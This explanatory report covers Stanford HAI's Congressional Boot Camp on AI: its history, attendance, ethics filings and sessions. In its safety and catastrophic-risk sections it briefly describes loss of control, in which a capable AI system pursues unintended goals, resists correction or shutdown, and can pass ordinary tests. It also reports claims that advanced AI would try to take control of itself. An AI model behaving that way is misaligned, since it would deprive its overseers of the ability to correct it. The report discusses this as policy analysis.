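# What Stanford's Congressional Boot Camp on AI Teaches, and Who Teaches It

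## How the boot camp works

The Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence is a three-day course for US congressional staff. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) has held it on the university's California campus every August since 2022. HAI supports research on AI, teaches executives and government officials, and publishes the AI Index, a yearly report on progress in the field. James Landay, a computer scientist, directs HAI. Russell Wald, its executive director, has worked on Stanford's courses for Congress since they began.

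The students are congressional staffers, who advise members and committees on policy and draft bills. Few of them are AI specialists. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the program booklet for the latest camp, has biographies of 24 staffers. One of them, Will Burns, works for Representative Jay Obernolte of California and was working on bills for a national AI framework, including whether federal law should override state law. Others worked mainly in other areas, including a health aide, an energy and environment adviser, and the chief clerk of the Senate Appropriations Committee. As late as October 2026, according to Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is...*, every House aide who handled AI appeared to cover several other subjects too, though Representative Nathaniel Moran was about to hire one who would work only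 on AI.

Congress had its own experts at the Office of Technology Assessment, an in-house think tank that closed in 1995, when Newt Gingrich was Speaker of the House. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, the writer Max Moran (2026) wants Congress to rebuild it. For now, outsiders do some of the teaching, including companies with a stake in AI legislation. In *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, Shaw (2026) reported that a dozen aides had flown to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that were pressing Congress to override state AI rules.

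Wald told VentureBeat in 2023 that Microsoft is "ultimately going to be a product lab," whereas Stanford is a teaching institution that can call on professors from many fields. He said the aim was to help staffers think critically, not to tell them what to do. But universities also have an interest in what Congress decides, because it votes on public research funding. In their welcome note to the 2026 class, Landay, Wald and Fei-Fei Li, HAI's founding director, credited publicly funded research for today's breakthroughs and argued that lasting leadership in AI requires sustained investment in academic research.

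Other universities also offer AI training to congressional staff. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) describes a Johns Hopkins meeting in Washington for about 50 staffers, and sessions at Princeton for congressional and federal agency staff. Stanford's course is unusual because it lasts three days and staffers have to fly across the country to attend. Wald refuses to hold it in Washington because, he said, "life is going to intervene," as when a staffer stays home because a child has a cold.

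### From cybersecurity to AI

Amy Zegart, Herb Lin and Wald founded the first Stanford boot camp for Congress in 2014, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the booklet for HAI's first camp. The 2014 camp covered cybersecurity. Wald recalled to VentureBeat that someone on the Intelligence Committee had told the organizers they would do the nation a service if they could move people from a three to a five on a ten-point scale of general knowledge.

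The program added AI in 2019. The 2022 booklet has a photograph of the 2019 class at the "Hoover Institution Boot Camp on Cyber & AI". Wald once managed government affairs at Hoover, a public policy institute at Stanford. Wald said one member of the 2019 class came from the House Ways and Means Committee and later became US Trade Representative, and VentureBeat took this to mean Katherine Tai.

HAI now counts the 2019 camp as the first in its own series. In a news item on the 2023 camp, Stanford HAI (2023) dated the launch to 2019 and gave a total of 76 attendees so far. That total is the sum of 24 people in 2019, 24 in 2022 and 28 in 2023, so it includes no camp in 2020 or 2021. The 2019 camp was therefore the first Stanford camp to cover AI, and the August 2022 camp was the first that HAI devoted to AI alone.

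John Etchemendy and Li, who directed HAI together in 2022, wrote to that class that the top AI conferences were publishing more than 71,000 papers a year and that no staffer could keep up, so the camp would pick out the developments that mattered most.

### Three days on campus

HAI scheduled fifteen sessions for August 10 to 12, 2026, five each day. Each was to last an hour, except the ninety-minute session on national security. Most are panels of two or three speakers, usually from Stanford, with a moderator.

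Monday's program starts shortly after 11 a.m., which gives staffers time to fly in from Washington the same day. Landay was to open with a talk on human-centered AI, the idea that designers should involve users and affected communities early. Panels on data, computer chips, safety and governance fill the afternoon. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson was the dinner speaker, and his topic was automation and the future of work.

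Tuesday and Wednesday begin with breakfast and a debrief. HAI staff lead a discussion of the main ideas from the sessions so far, preview the day and take questions, according to the 2025 syllabus included in Stanford HAI's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025). In 2022 and 2023 HAI set aside half an hour each morning for breakfast and debrief together; in 2026 it allowed fifteen minutes on Tuesday and thirty on Wednesday.

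After a session on health care, Tuesday's group was scheduled to walk to the Stanford Robotics Center for just under an hour, then return for a panel on robots. In 2025 HAI promised demonstrations there and some history of automation. Sessions on education and the government's own use of AI come after lunch. At four o'clock the class moves to another building for the industry session, a yearly panel of company executives and investors, followed by a reception and the main keynote dinner. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, was scheduled to speak at the 2026 dinner with Li and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

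Wednesday begins off the main campus with an hour at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, where scientists use AI and other tools in physics, chemistry, biology and medicine. The remaining sessions cover scientific discovery, energy, national security, law and AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. A fireside chat on coming developments was scheduled to end at 7:30 p.m.

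This adds up to fifteen and a half hours of sessions on nearly as many subjects. That leaves time only for a survey, and Wald has never presented the camp as technical training. "We're not telling people to get their laptops out," he told VentureBeat. He wants staffers to learn what the technology can and cannot do and how it affects society. The practical parts change from year to year. The 2022 schedule included a trip to Stanford's Virtual Human Interaction Lab, and the 2023 class had a three-hour crisis simulation.

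Staffers who finish the course receive a certificate of completion from Stanford University. Neither the booklets nor the syllabi include an exam.

### Who gets in

Stanford HAI wants mid- to senior-level staff with an interest in technology policy, according to its web page *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026). They must attend in person. HAI does not accept congressional fellows, because it designed the course for permanent staff. Stanford pays for participants' flights, hotel, meals and local transport.

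Wald told VentureBeat that HAI aims for a mix of participants by race, gender, party, chamber and committee. "You don't want everyone coming from the Senate Intelligence Committee, right?" he said. Applications rose 40% for the 2023 camp, the first after the release of ChatGPT.

The best attendance figures for the early years come from LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff and their travel. It counted the participants listed in House and Senate travel disclosures. The table combines LegiStorm's figures for 2022 to 2024 with a count of the biographies in the 2026 booklet.

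| Camp | Staffers | Democratic | Republican | Party not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| 2023 | 32 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
| 2024 | 27 | 13 | 13 | 1 |
| 2025 | no full count | – | – | – |
| 2026 (expected) | 24 | 11 | 10 | 3 |

In every year with a full count, the numbers of Democratic and Republican staffers have differed by no more than two. The 2024 class included aides to House Speaker Mike Johnson and Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries. The 2026 list has 14 people from the House and 10 from the Senate. The three without a party work for committees.

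The 2022 figures are the best supported. LegiStorm's *Aug. 08-Aug. 11, 2022 group trip to Stanford, CA*, a set of individual trip records, has the same 24 travelers and the same party split. The 2023 figure is less certain because HAI reported 28 attendees that year, four fewer than LegiStorm. The most likely explanation is that some participant lists date from before the trip and include people who later dropped out.

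The 2025 paperwork shows how such a list can be wrong, and leaves that year's total attendance unclear. A list of 15 House participants seems to date from early July, six weeks before the camp. After the trip, HAI reported its spending on eight House staffers in the House Committee on Ethics' *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form*. One of them, Monica Luna Navarrete of Representative Sarah McBride's office, is not on the July list. HAI filed a separate form for Alan McQuinn of the House science committee. So at least nine of the 16 House staffers named in these filings attended, not counting staffers from the Senate.

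### The 72-hour clock and the Chatham House Rule

Congressional ethics rules govern who may pay for a staffer's trip and for how long. In a set of questions and answers for the 2023 class, Stanford HAI (2023) apologized that it could not pay for rides to the airport in Washington on the first morning. Paying would "start the 72-hour clock", and the program already took up the full 72 hours. The group was due to land in San Francisco at 9:41 on Monday morning and take off again at 9:00 on Thursday, a little over 71 hours later.

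Most of what the public can learn about the camp comes from filings required by the same ethics rules. At least 30 days before a trip, a House staffer must send the Ethics Committee a form from the sponsor with an hour-by-hour agenda, and the committee decides whether to approve the trip. Within 15 days of returning, the staffer must file the papers again with the Clerk of the House, this time with the actual costs. The 2025 form lists costs of about $1,525 for each of eight staffers: $527.62 for transportation, $576 for three hotel nights, $322 for meals and $99.40 for ground transport. HAI's syllabi for 2023 and 2025 are public because they were included in filings like these. They name the speakers and, for most events, include a paragraph on what HAI meant the session to cover.

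Most discussions at the camp are private. In 2023 Stanford HAI put all sessions except the industry session and the keynote dinner under the Chatham House Rule, which lets listeners use what they hear but not reveal who said it. HAI warned that journalists might attend those two events. It did not invite the press to the daytime panels, and told staffers that nobody would record the discussions. Staffers could still speak to reporters about their own experience, and HAI asked those who wanted to do so to tell the organizers.

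HAI seems to have followed roughly the same rule since. Its web page has videos of the 2023 keynote and of two events from 2025, the industry session and the keynote dinner. These are the kinds of event it exempted in 2023. Outsiders can watch executives and former officials talk to the class, but they cannot hear the professors who do most of the teaching, or the questions staffers ask them. For those sessions, outsiders have only the descriptions and speaker lists. HAI wrote both in advance, so they don't show whether speakers attended or followed the descriptions.

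## Sessions on how AI works, its safety and its regulation

From 2022 to 2025 the camp's program included an introductory lecture by Peter Norvig, "Mapping the AI Landscape". Norvig co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's leading textbook, and co-taught an online AI class that 160,000 people signed up for, according to Stanford HAI's 2022 booklet. HAI's description of the lecture, which was the same every year, lists neural networks, gradient descent, supervised and unsupervised learning, and the difference between narrow and general AI. Most of the camp's other technical sessions are hard to follow without these ideas.

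### How a model learns

A neural network is a program made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the output to the next layer. A large model has billions of weights. Training sets them automatically, usually by gradient descent, which measures how wrong the model's output is and then nudges every weight in the direction that makes the error smaller.

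One step with a single weight shows how this works. (The numbers are an illustration and do not come from Norvig's lecture.) Suppose the model is y = wx, and the one training example has x = 2 and y = 6. If w starts at 1, the model predicts 2. It is off by 4, so the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is

2x(wx − y) = 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16.

A negative slope means raising w will lower the error. With a step size of 0.1, w goes up by 0.1 × 16 = 1.6, to 2.6. The model now predicts 5.2, and the squared error has dropped to 0.64. A second step takes w to 2.92, close to the right answer of 3. With a step size of 0.3, the first step would overshoot to w = 5.8, and the squared error would nearly double, to about 31.

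This example is supervised learning, because the data included the right answer, 6. A more realistic example is a set of X-rays that doctors have marked as showing a tumor or not. In unsupervised learning, the data have no such answers and the program looks for patterns, for instance by sorting shoppers into groups with similar habits. Language models fall somewhere in between. They learn by predicting the next word of a text, and the right answer is the word that comes next. Because nobody has to label the text, developers can train the models on so much of the internet.

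HAI's list does not include reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different approaches and training strengthens the ones that score well. Developers now rely on it to train agents. Norvig may have covered it, since the list ends with "and more".

Narrow AI does one kind of job, such as playing chess or reading scans. General AI would handle the whole range of intellectual work that people do. The distinction was fairly clear in 2022, but it is much less clear now that a single model can write software, translate a contract and plan a trip.

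### Foundation models

The 2022 class also had an hour on foundation models with Percy Liang, who directs Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, and Rishi Bommasani, then one of Liang's doctoral students. A foundation model is one that developers train on a huge amount of data and then adapt to many uses. They might train it further on legal documents or just give it written instructions. The initial training costs far more than the adapting, so many products depend on a few models, and a flaw in one model can show up in all the products built on it.

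Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022) is one of the few public accounts of what a lecturer told the class. In a session that HAI had billed as "the basics", Liang made an argument about who holds power over AI. Liang said that big technology companies were racing to build giant models and that the competition was making them secretive. Researchers used to share data and technical advances, but companies now controlled the most capable models and did not release the datasets. Liang compared the models to infrastructure and said that private control of all the roads would be a bad way to build infrastructure for society.

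A year later HAI made governance a separate subject. In the syllabus for the first camp after ChatGPT's release, Liang had 45 minutes for the basics, and the session's description now included ChatGPT as an example (Stanford HAI, 2023). Bommasani and Daniel Zhang, who managed HAI's policy initiatives, had an hour on how governments were regulating these models, with transparency, accountability and inclusivity as the main considerations. HAI kept both sessions in 2024, but the agenda for the last day, *2024 Congressional Boot Camp* (Stanford HAI, 2024), listed the governance session's considerations as transparency, copyrights and privacy. Bommasani's fellow panelists that year were Mark Lemley, a law professor, and Jennifer King, who studies privacy.

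### What replaced the introductory lectures

The table shows the minutes that HAI scheduled for each technical, risk and governance session.

| Session | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping the AI Landscape | 60 | 60 | 60 | 45 | – |
| Basics of foundation models | 60 | 45 | 45 | – | – |
| Compute and chips | – | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Human-centered AI | – | – | – | 30 | 60 |
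| AI agents | – | – | – | 60 | 60 |
| Mitigating risk | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Governance | – | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Norvig's and Liang's lectures took two hours in total in 2022, and neither was still in the program by 2026. The session on compute first appears in Stanford HAI's *2024 Congressional Bootcamp* (2024), the agenda for that year's opening day. The other two additions probably date from 2025, because Stanford HAI's *2024 Congressional Boot Camp Speakers* (2024) lists only one of their speakers, Alex "Sandy" Pentland, and he seems to have spoken about data that year.

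HAI's general description of the 2025 course was out of date. The final syllabus, attached to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Employee Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025), has no session on foundation models. Yet HAI still promised "understanding and regulating foundation models" in the syllabus's opening paragraphs and on the event's web page (Stanford HAI, 2025). It had reused its text from 2023, including the promise of a three-hour crisis simulation that was also no longer on the schedule. The hour-by-hour agendas are therefore a better guide to the course than the general description.

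James Landay's talk on human-centered AI now comes first. In the 2025 syllabus, HAI said designers should involve users and communities early and also try to forecast and soften a project's effects on society. A staffer could understand all of these ideas about running an AI project without knowing how a model learns.

Compute means the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run models. The session on it is the closest to Norvig's old subject, because gradient descent uses compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each piece of text (roughly a word). A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion words, would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One chip doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 190 years. Ten thousand such chips could in theory finish in a week, though real ones run well below full speed.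 This is why the session also covers energy use and national competitiveness, and why governments take an interest in chips. They can count chips and restrict them at the border, whereas anyone who has a trained model can copy the file.

Pentland and the computer scientist Diyi Yang were scheduled to teach the agents session in both 2025 and 2026. An agent is usually a language model running in a loop. It gets a goal, takes an action such as searching the web or running code, reads the result and decides what to do next. HAI's examples are making travel arrangements and ordering prescription refills. The concerns it lists are labor disruption, security vulnerabilities and "delegation of control". The moderator, Andy Zhang, led Cybench, a set of tests of how well language-model agents can carry out cyberattacks and other security tasks.

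It is not clear why HAI dropped the introduction, and the conveners did not explain it in their welcome note to the 2026 class. They may have decided that staffers no longer need one four years after ChatGPT. Some of the class already worked on AI full time or close to it, but others did not. For a health or appropriations aide, the 2026 schedule goes straight to data, chips and risk, and none of Monday's session descriptions includes an explanation of what training is.

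### Safety as an engineering problem

"Mitigating Risk: Implementing Safe and Robust AI" is the one technical session that has been on the program every year, and HAI has changed only a few words of its description since 2022. The description gives driverless vehicles and autonomous aircraft as examples. It lists three difficulties: biased inputs, constantly changing conditions and explainability, or working out why a model gave a particular answer. The speakers were also to discuss how developers trade efficiency against risk.

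Mykel Kochenderfer, an aerospace engineer, has been on the schedule for this session all five times, and the description fits his work. His early research led to ACAS X, a program to develop collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, which tell pilots when to climb or dive. A system that warns too readily causes needless maneuvers and teaches crews to distrust it, but one that waits too long will miss a real collision. No setting removes both errors, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and HAI calls such decisions "often politically fraught".

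In this sense of safety, the danger is that a system fails at its job. A car that has learned to drive in sunshine may miss a pedestrian in snow. The remedies are testing, better data and a human or mechanical backup. Misuse is a different problem, in which the system does what its user wants, but the user wants something harmful, such as a convincing fake video or help with a cyberattack. More reliable software does not help here and can make things worse, so developers have to limit access, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and watch for abuse. The third problem is loss of control, in which a capable system pursues something its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. Such a system might pass every ordinary test of robustness, because those tests are designed to detect other kinds of failure.

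HAI's descriptions cover only some kinds of misuse. The 2022 and 2023 programs both had a session on disinformation and deepfakes, and the 2023 syllabus mentions surveillance and human rights abuses by authoritarian governments. Neither the 2023 nor the 2025 syllabus mentions AI helping people build biological weapons. Loss of control is also absent from both syllabi, and from the 2026 descriptions of the risk, governance, security and agents sessions. The nearest phrase, "delegation of control", describes something milder, such as letting an agent book flights, where a person hands over a decision on purpose and can take it back.

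Still, a lecturer may cover topics that the session description leaves out, as happened in 2025. HAI's description of that year's national security session was about espionage and American intelligence agencies. But in the session, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, warned of malicious use and of losing control over advanced AI systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Reshapes Global Power* (2025). Kahl recommended that the United States and China look for common ground on dangerous AI scenarios, as the superpowers did on arms control in the Cold War. HAI counted 24 staffers at that camp, and they heard about catastrophic risk from a foreign policy specialist.

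The same could have happened in the risk session. Anthony Corso, Kochenderfer's partner in 2022, was executive director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, but he researched aviation and other safety-critical systems. Sanmi Koyejo, scheduled for 2026, studies how to make machine learning trustworthy, mainly in neuroscience and health care. Their biographies suggest that the engineering sense of safety was the main one taught, but not that it was the only one.

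### The governance panel

By 2025 the governance session covered all of AI instead of foundation models alone. HAI also removed the list of considerations, so the description no longer includes transparency, copyright or any other specific goal. Its two examples of what governments are trying are institutes that help them evaluate AI and laws that put guardrails around model development. The 2025 panelists were Bommasani, Lemley, the sociologist Angèle Christin and the political theorist Rob Reich. For 2026 HAI scheduled Bommasani, Reich and Deborah Raji, with Daniel Zhang as moderator.

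The biographies in Stanford HAI's 2026 booklet suggest that these three approach regulation from different angles. Bommasani, who has been on the program every year, studies transparency, harm and power in relation to foundation models. Reich writes about democracy and the governance of new technology, and in 2024–25 was a senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, an example of the government institutes mentioned in the session description. Raji works on legal and institutional accountability for AI systems that people already use, including automated decision systems, recommendation systems and large language models. When she joined HAI in the fall of 2026, HAI's news page introduced her work with the question of who is responsible when AI causes harm.

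Bommasani and Raji had already advised a government together when they co-wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), which a joint state working group published that June. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models. Eight of the report's 23 authors were on the 2026 boot camp schedule as speakers or moderators, including Fei-Fei Li and the law professors Daniel Ho and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Staffers might reasonably keep this in mind, because Congress was considering whether to override state AI laws, and several of their teachers had helped a state decide its AI policy.

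This evidence doesn't establish what the panelists think about catastrophic risk. Putting one's name to a report with 22 other people is weak evidence of a personal view, and the biographies of Bommasani, Raji, Reich, Kochenderfer and Koyejo cover what they study but include no position on whether advanced AI might escape human control. Reich's year at the AI Safety Institute is the closest thing to evidence of such a position, but it shows only an interest in how governments evaluate models.

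### How much time for catastrophic risk?

Some people who want Congress to act on catastrophic risk believe that staffers need to hear about it early and often. One contributor to *Speaking to Congressional Staffers About AI Risk*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, said that staffers have something like a hundred other priorities, so "merely exposing and re-exposing them to these ideas can be helpful". Another comment, based on experience in Washington, was that Congress had no ready-made opinions on AI policy and that many people there wanted to learn, though this might not last. A skeptic replied that people are pushing the other hundred priorities too, and that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen.

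Anthony Aguirre is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which studies threats to humanity's survival. In a 2023 article in The Spokesman-Review, he said that AI systems able to reason better than humans would try to take control of themselves, and that constraining them would become more and more complicated. On this view, rules have to be in place before such systems exist, so a later session would come too late.

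Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, put AI's present uses first. He told Politico that he did worry about "those existential things", but that most Americans did not realize AI was already sorting résumés and choosing the ads on their phones. Other members of Congress have raised similarly practical questions. At a House roundtable covered by Newsday, James Walkinshaw of Virginia was alarmed that federal workers might be using chatbots to handle sensitive government data, and William Timmons of South Carolina asked whether it should be illegal to use someone's likeness in AI-generated pornography. Their staffers will need answers to those questions soon. Politico also reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, was paying for AI and biosecurity staffers in congressional offices, so people concerned about that risk had other ways to reach Congress.

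The two sides are closer than they sound. Aguirre wanted people to worry about loss of control "along with present-day problems", and Booker did not dismiss that concern. They disagree about how to divide limited attention. The boot camp already gives most of its fifteen and a half hours to present uses and near-term effects, with separate sessions on health care, education, energy, robots and government services.

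The case for adding loss of control to the written program therefore seems stronger than the case against. Without a new session, the risk hour could cover how evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities and for behavior its developers did not intend, alongside the existing material on cars and aircraft. Staffers who draft rules for AI models need to know how far they can trust such tests. Daniel Park, a member of the 2026 class and policy counsel to Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, was already "especially interested in AI alignment and control", according to his biography in the booklet.

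## Sessions on security, misinformation, privacy, health care and work

The boot camp has given more time to national security than to any other policy subject. HAI scheduled two hours for it in 2022 and four hours in both 2023 and 2024, but only ninety minutes in 2026.

### Spies and China

The 2022 session on intelligence paired Amy Zegart, who has written a book on why American agencies missed the September 11 plot, with Harold Trinkunas, a foreign policy scholar. Stanford HAI wrote in its description that poor public understanding of spying was "fueling conspiracy theories and hurting intelligence policy" and that AI had created an "adapt-or-fail moment" for the agencies. The agencies collect more images and messages than their analysts can look at, so they can use software to sort them, and so can other countries' agencies.

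A separate session, "The China Challenge", ran in 2022 and 2023. The speakers were Oriana Skylar Mastro, who studies China's military and serves in the Air Force Reserve, and Graham Webster, whose project DigiChina translates and analyzes Chinese technology policy. HAI wrote that Beijing wanted to lead in AI for economic, political and military advantage, and that the Communist Party used AI to commit human rights abuses. The speakers were to explain how the United States could keep its values and its "technological superiority". HAI assumed the United States should stay ahead. A staffer might also want to know the contest's risks, for instance whether it makes both countries less careful.

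Stanford HAI's article *AI Reshapes Global Power* describes the 2025 security panel. The computer scientist Chris Manning said there that language models had kept improving quickly, while smartphones now change only a little each year. But he warned against overstating progress, since computer vision and robotics still had major unsolved problems. He expected AI to automate work in every industry and so affect national power through the economy. He recommended responding to Chinese competition by sustaining strong American universities, which train the people who start technology companies.

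Zegart argued that governments are bad at measuring this kind of power. They can count tanks, but companies and universities produce most knowledge about AI, which starts out unclassified, moves easily between countries and can't be taken back once it has spread. As evidence, Zegart pointed to her own analysis of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, which found that more than half of its researchers had done all their education and training in China. This shows that a leading Chinese lab could recruit at home, but one company's staff is weaker evidence about which country has more talent overall.

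Colin Kahl, who ran defense policy at the Pentagon from 2021 to 2023, said there were several AI races. American companies led in building the best models, but he thought their lead had shrunk from a year or two to perhaps six to nine months. The Pentagon had been slow to adopt AI because it lacked both access to the latest models and people who understood them. Kahl thought China had the advantage in spreading AI through the economy because of its factories and commitment to robotics. China was also building more digital infrastructure abroad, which could spread its censorship and surveillance.

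Kahl's distinction is useful for people who write bills, because each race needs a different policy. Restricting chip exports might slow Chinese labs, but it would not help American officers learn to use AI models. Kahl also warned about a race to the bottom on safety.

For 2026, HAI scheduled Kahl and Zegart again, with the computer scientist Yejin Choi, who studies AI safety and the limits of language models. HAI retitled the session "Strategic Competition Lessons for the United States" but kept the description of the 2024 intelligence session word for word. The description is about espionage and does not mention China.

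### The Taiwan Strait simulation

On the last day of the 2023 camp, staffers spent three hours in a mock meeting of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military crises. They had to respond to a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, between China and Taiwan, in which the United States might use AI. Mastro and Trinkunas ran the exercise with Brad Boyd, who had directed work on AI for combat at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Four master's students helped facilitate. Tech Brew's *Hill staffers get schooled on AI* (2023) and HAI both reported that the simulation took place.

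Stanford HAI's 2023 syllabus divides the exercise into a briefing and first phase, a working lunch, and a second phase with an "outbrief", or report on the results. The syllabus does not include the scenario or the players' roles. In most exercises of this kind, players agree on a response and then face new events that follow from it.

AI could make such a crisis harder. In a hypothetical case, software identifies an approaching ship as hostile with 90% confidence, and the navy has two minutes to act. Waiting for a person to check could get people killed if the software is right, and firing could start a war if it is wrong. A staffer in a simulation has to decide how long to wait, rather than simply agree, as in a lecture, that humans should stay in control.

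In 2023, HAI held Mastro's China lecture for staffers straight after the crisis simulation. The simulation was also on the 2024 program, according to the syllabus in a travel filing from the House Committee on Ethics (2024). That year Trinkunas worked with Jacob Ganz of the Hoover Institution's wargaming program and HAI's Drew Spence.

The 2026 schedule does not include the simulation. Stanford HAI's general description of the 2025 camp still mentioned one, but the wording was reused from earlier years, so it is weak evidence that the simulation took place. HAI gave no reason for dropping the exercise, but laboratory visits now take up some of the time. The 2026 trip to SLAC, including breakfast and bus rides, fills the first two and a half hours of the last day. Staffers see more research this way, but they no longer have a scheduled exercise that requires them to make decisions under pressure.

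### Deepfakes and the law

Each year from 2022 to 2024, the camp held a session on disinformation and deepfakes called "Digital Dupes". Riana Pfefferkorn, a lawyer who studies technology policy, spoke at all three. She was joined by Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, in 2022; the political scientist Michael Tomz in 2023; and Dave Willner of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center in 2024.

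In 2022 HAI linked deepfakes to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes images while another learns to distinguish them from real photographs. Training improves both until the fakes become hard to spot. The 2023 syllabus uses the broader term "generative AI". This was a sensible change, because many newer image generators instead start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears.

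HAI worried that people may believe fakes, and also that they may stop believing real recordings, which lets a politician caught on tape dismiss the evidence as AI-generated. Better detection helps mainly with the first problem. For the second, people need a way to show that a recording is genuine, such as a digital signature that the camera adds when it makes the recording.

The 2026 program has no deepfake session. The theme of the keynote dinner also changed, from AI and democracy in 2022 through 2024 to global competition in 2025 and American industry in 2026. Members of Congress still had questions about deepfakes, such as William Timmons's question about AI-generated pornography.

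The 2026 schedule included a new session, "Updating the Law in the Age of AI", with Pfefferkorn and Nathaniel Persily, who studies election law and the governance of technology. HAI wanted them to discuss how to adapt laws written before the internet. One example is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which treats emails differently once they are more than 180 days old. That made more sense when storage was expensive and few people kept old messages.

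Deepfakes may well have come up, since both speakers work on related questions. In *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Liu found that most schools were not yet addressing the risk with their students. But an hour on all of technology law left less time for deepfakes than the hour devoted to them.

### Data, bias and privacy

"The Fuel of AI: Data (and Its Perils)" has been on every program, and its description has hardly changed. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher, and James Zou, who works on making AI reliable, mainly in medicine, have been scheduled for it every year except 2024. In the description, HAI lists the difficulty of getting and cleaning data, the biases in it, and disagreements over privacy and ownership. HAI also warns of "non-obvious proxies", or data that stand in for something else.

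Suppose a bank deletes race from its records so that its lending software can't consider it. In a segregated city, a customer's postal code still reveals a lot about race. If past loan officers treated Black applicants unfairly, the software can learn to repeat their decisions by using the postal code. Deleting the postal code may not help either, because shopping habits or the name of a school can reveal some of the same information. To find the bias, the bank has to compare results across racial groups, which requires the data it deleted.

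A proxy can also be the thing the software is trying to predict. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health risks of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that chose patients for extra care by predicting how much each would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. The result would have been unfair even if the cost data were perfectly accurate. Correcting the underestimate would have raised the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

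King has studied alternatives to "notice and consent", the system in which a company posts a privacy policy and users click to accept it. Few people read the policies. AI weakens the system further because a company may not know what it will later train on a customer's data, and it cannot easily remove one person's messages from a trained model. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of six American AI developers. All six appeared to use customers' chats for training by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The paper gives a good idea of King's concerns, though the class may have heard about others.

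In 2022 and 2023 King also took part in a session on addiction with the psychiatrist Anna Lembke. The 2022 description covers games whose algorithms persuade players that they are about to win, and ads timed to arrive when people are most likely to buy. The personal data that makes a service convenient can also help a company find those moments.

### Health care

HAI's health care session covers AI's potential to make diagnoses faster and better, improve treatments, make hospitals safer and predict the shapes of proteins, which could aid the search for new drugs. It also covers the shortage of health workers, the weak evaluation of medical devices and uncertainty over legal responsibility. The 2025 and 2026 speakers' expertise closely matches these subjects. Curtis Langlotz uses AI to find disease in medical images, Nigam Shah is chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, and Michelle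 Mello is a professor of law and health policy.

Judging by its speakers, the panel used to cover inequality more. Alyce Adams, who researches racial and economic gaps in treatment, was on the program from 2022 to 2024. Mello joined in 2024, and Adams was not on the panel in 2025 or 2026.

Medical AI tools are difficult to evaluate because their usefulness depends on who the patients are. Suppose software finds 90% of tumors and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. At a clinic where 1% of 10,000 patients have a tumor, it catches 90 of the 100 tumors but also flags 495 healthy people, so about 85% of its alarms are false. At a specialist hospital where 20% have tumors, only about 18% of its alarms are false. A regulator who sees results from the specialist hospital could badly misjudge how the software will do at the clinic.

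Tests of chatbots have another problem, because answering exam questions is easier than caring for a patient with incomplete records. In an October 2026 article for Stanford HAI, *Measuring What Medical AI Can Actually Do*, Shah and Jonathan Chen described three years of building harder and more realistic tests for medical AI.

If the software misses a tumor and the radiologist trusts the result, the patient could sue the radiologist for careless reading, the hospital for choosing or supervising the tool badly, or the developer for selling a defective product. Each could blame another. The radiologist relied on a tool the hospital supplied, and the developer may have told doctors to check every result.

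Mello and Guha (2024) explained in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* that patients can struggle to prove that software had a specific design defect, especially when its workings are opaque. They advised hospitals to match their precautions to the risk of each tool and to negotiate who pays when something goes wrong. Contracts can divide liability between a hospital and a developer, but they don't establish whom a patient should sue. Congress could make this clearer, but doctors may avoid useful tools if they bear most of the risk, and developers have less reason to test their tools if they bear little of it.

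### Work

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has been on every program, and HAI gave him a dinner slot in 2023, 2025 and 2026. HAI's description of his talk contrasts a future in which AI replaces workers and the profits go to a few people with one in which AI helps workers do more.

A customer service department could have a chatbot answer callers by itself and employ fewer people, or have the same chatbot suggest answers to employees, which may soon let a newcomer do as well as a veteran. Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that workers keep their bargaining power only as long as machines can't do the work without them. He thought technologists, executives and policymakers all had too much incentive to favor replacing workers.

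But augmentation does not guarantee that people keep their jobs. If AI lets each employee handle twice as many calls and the number of calls stays the same, the company needs half as many employees. It will keep them all only if lower costs bring in enough new business or it finds them other work.

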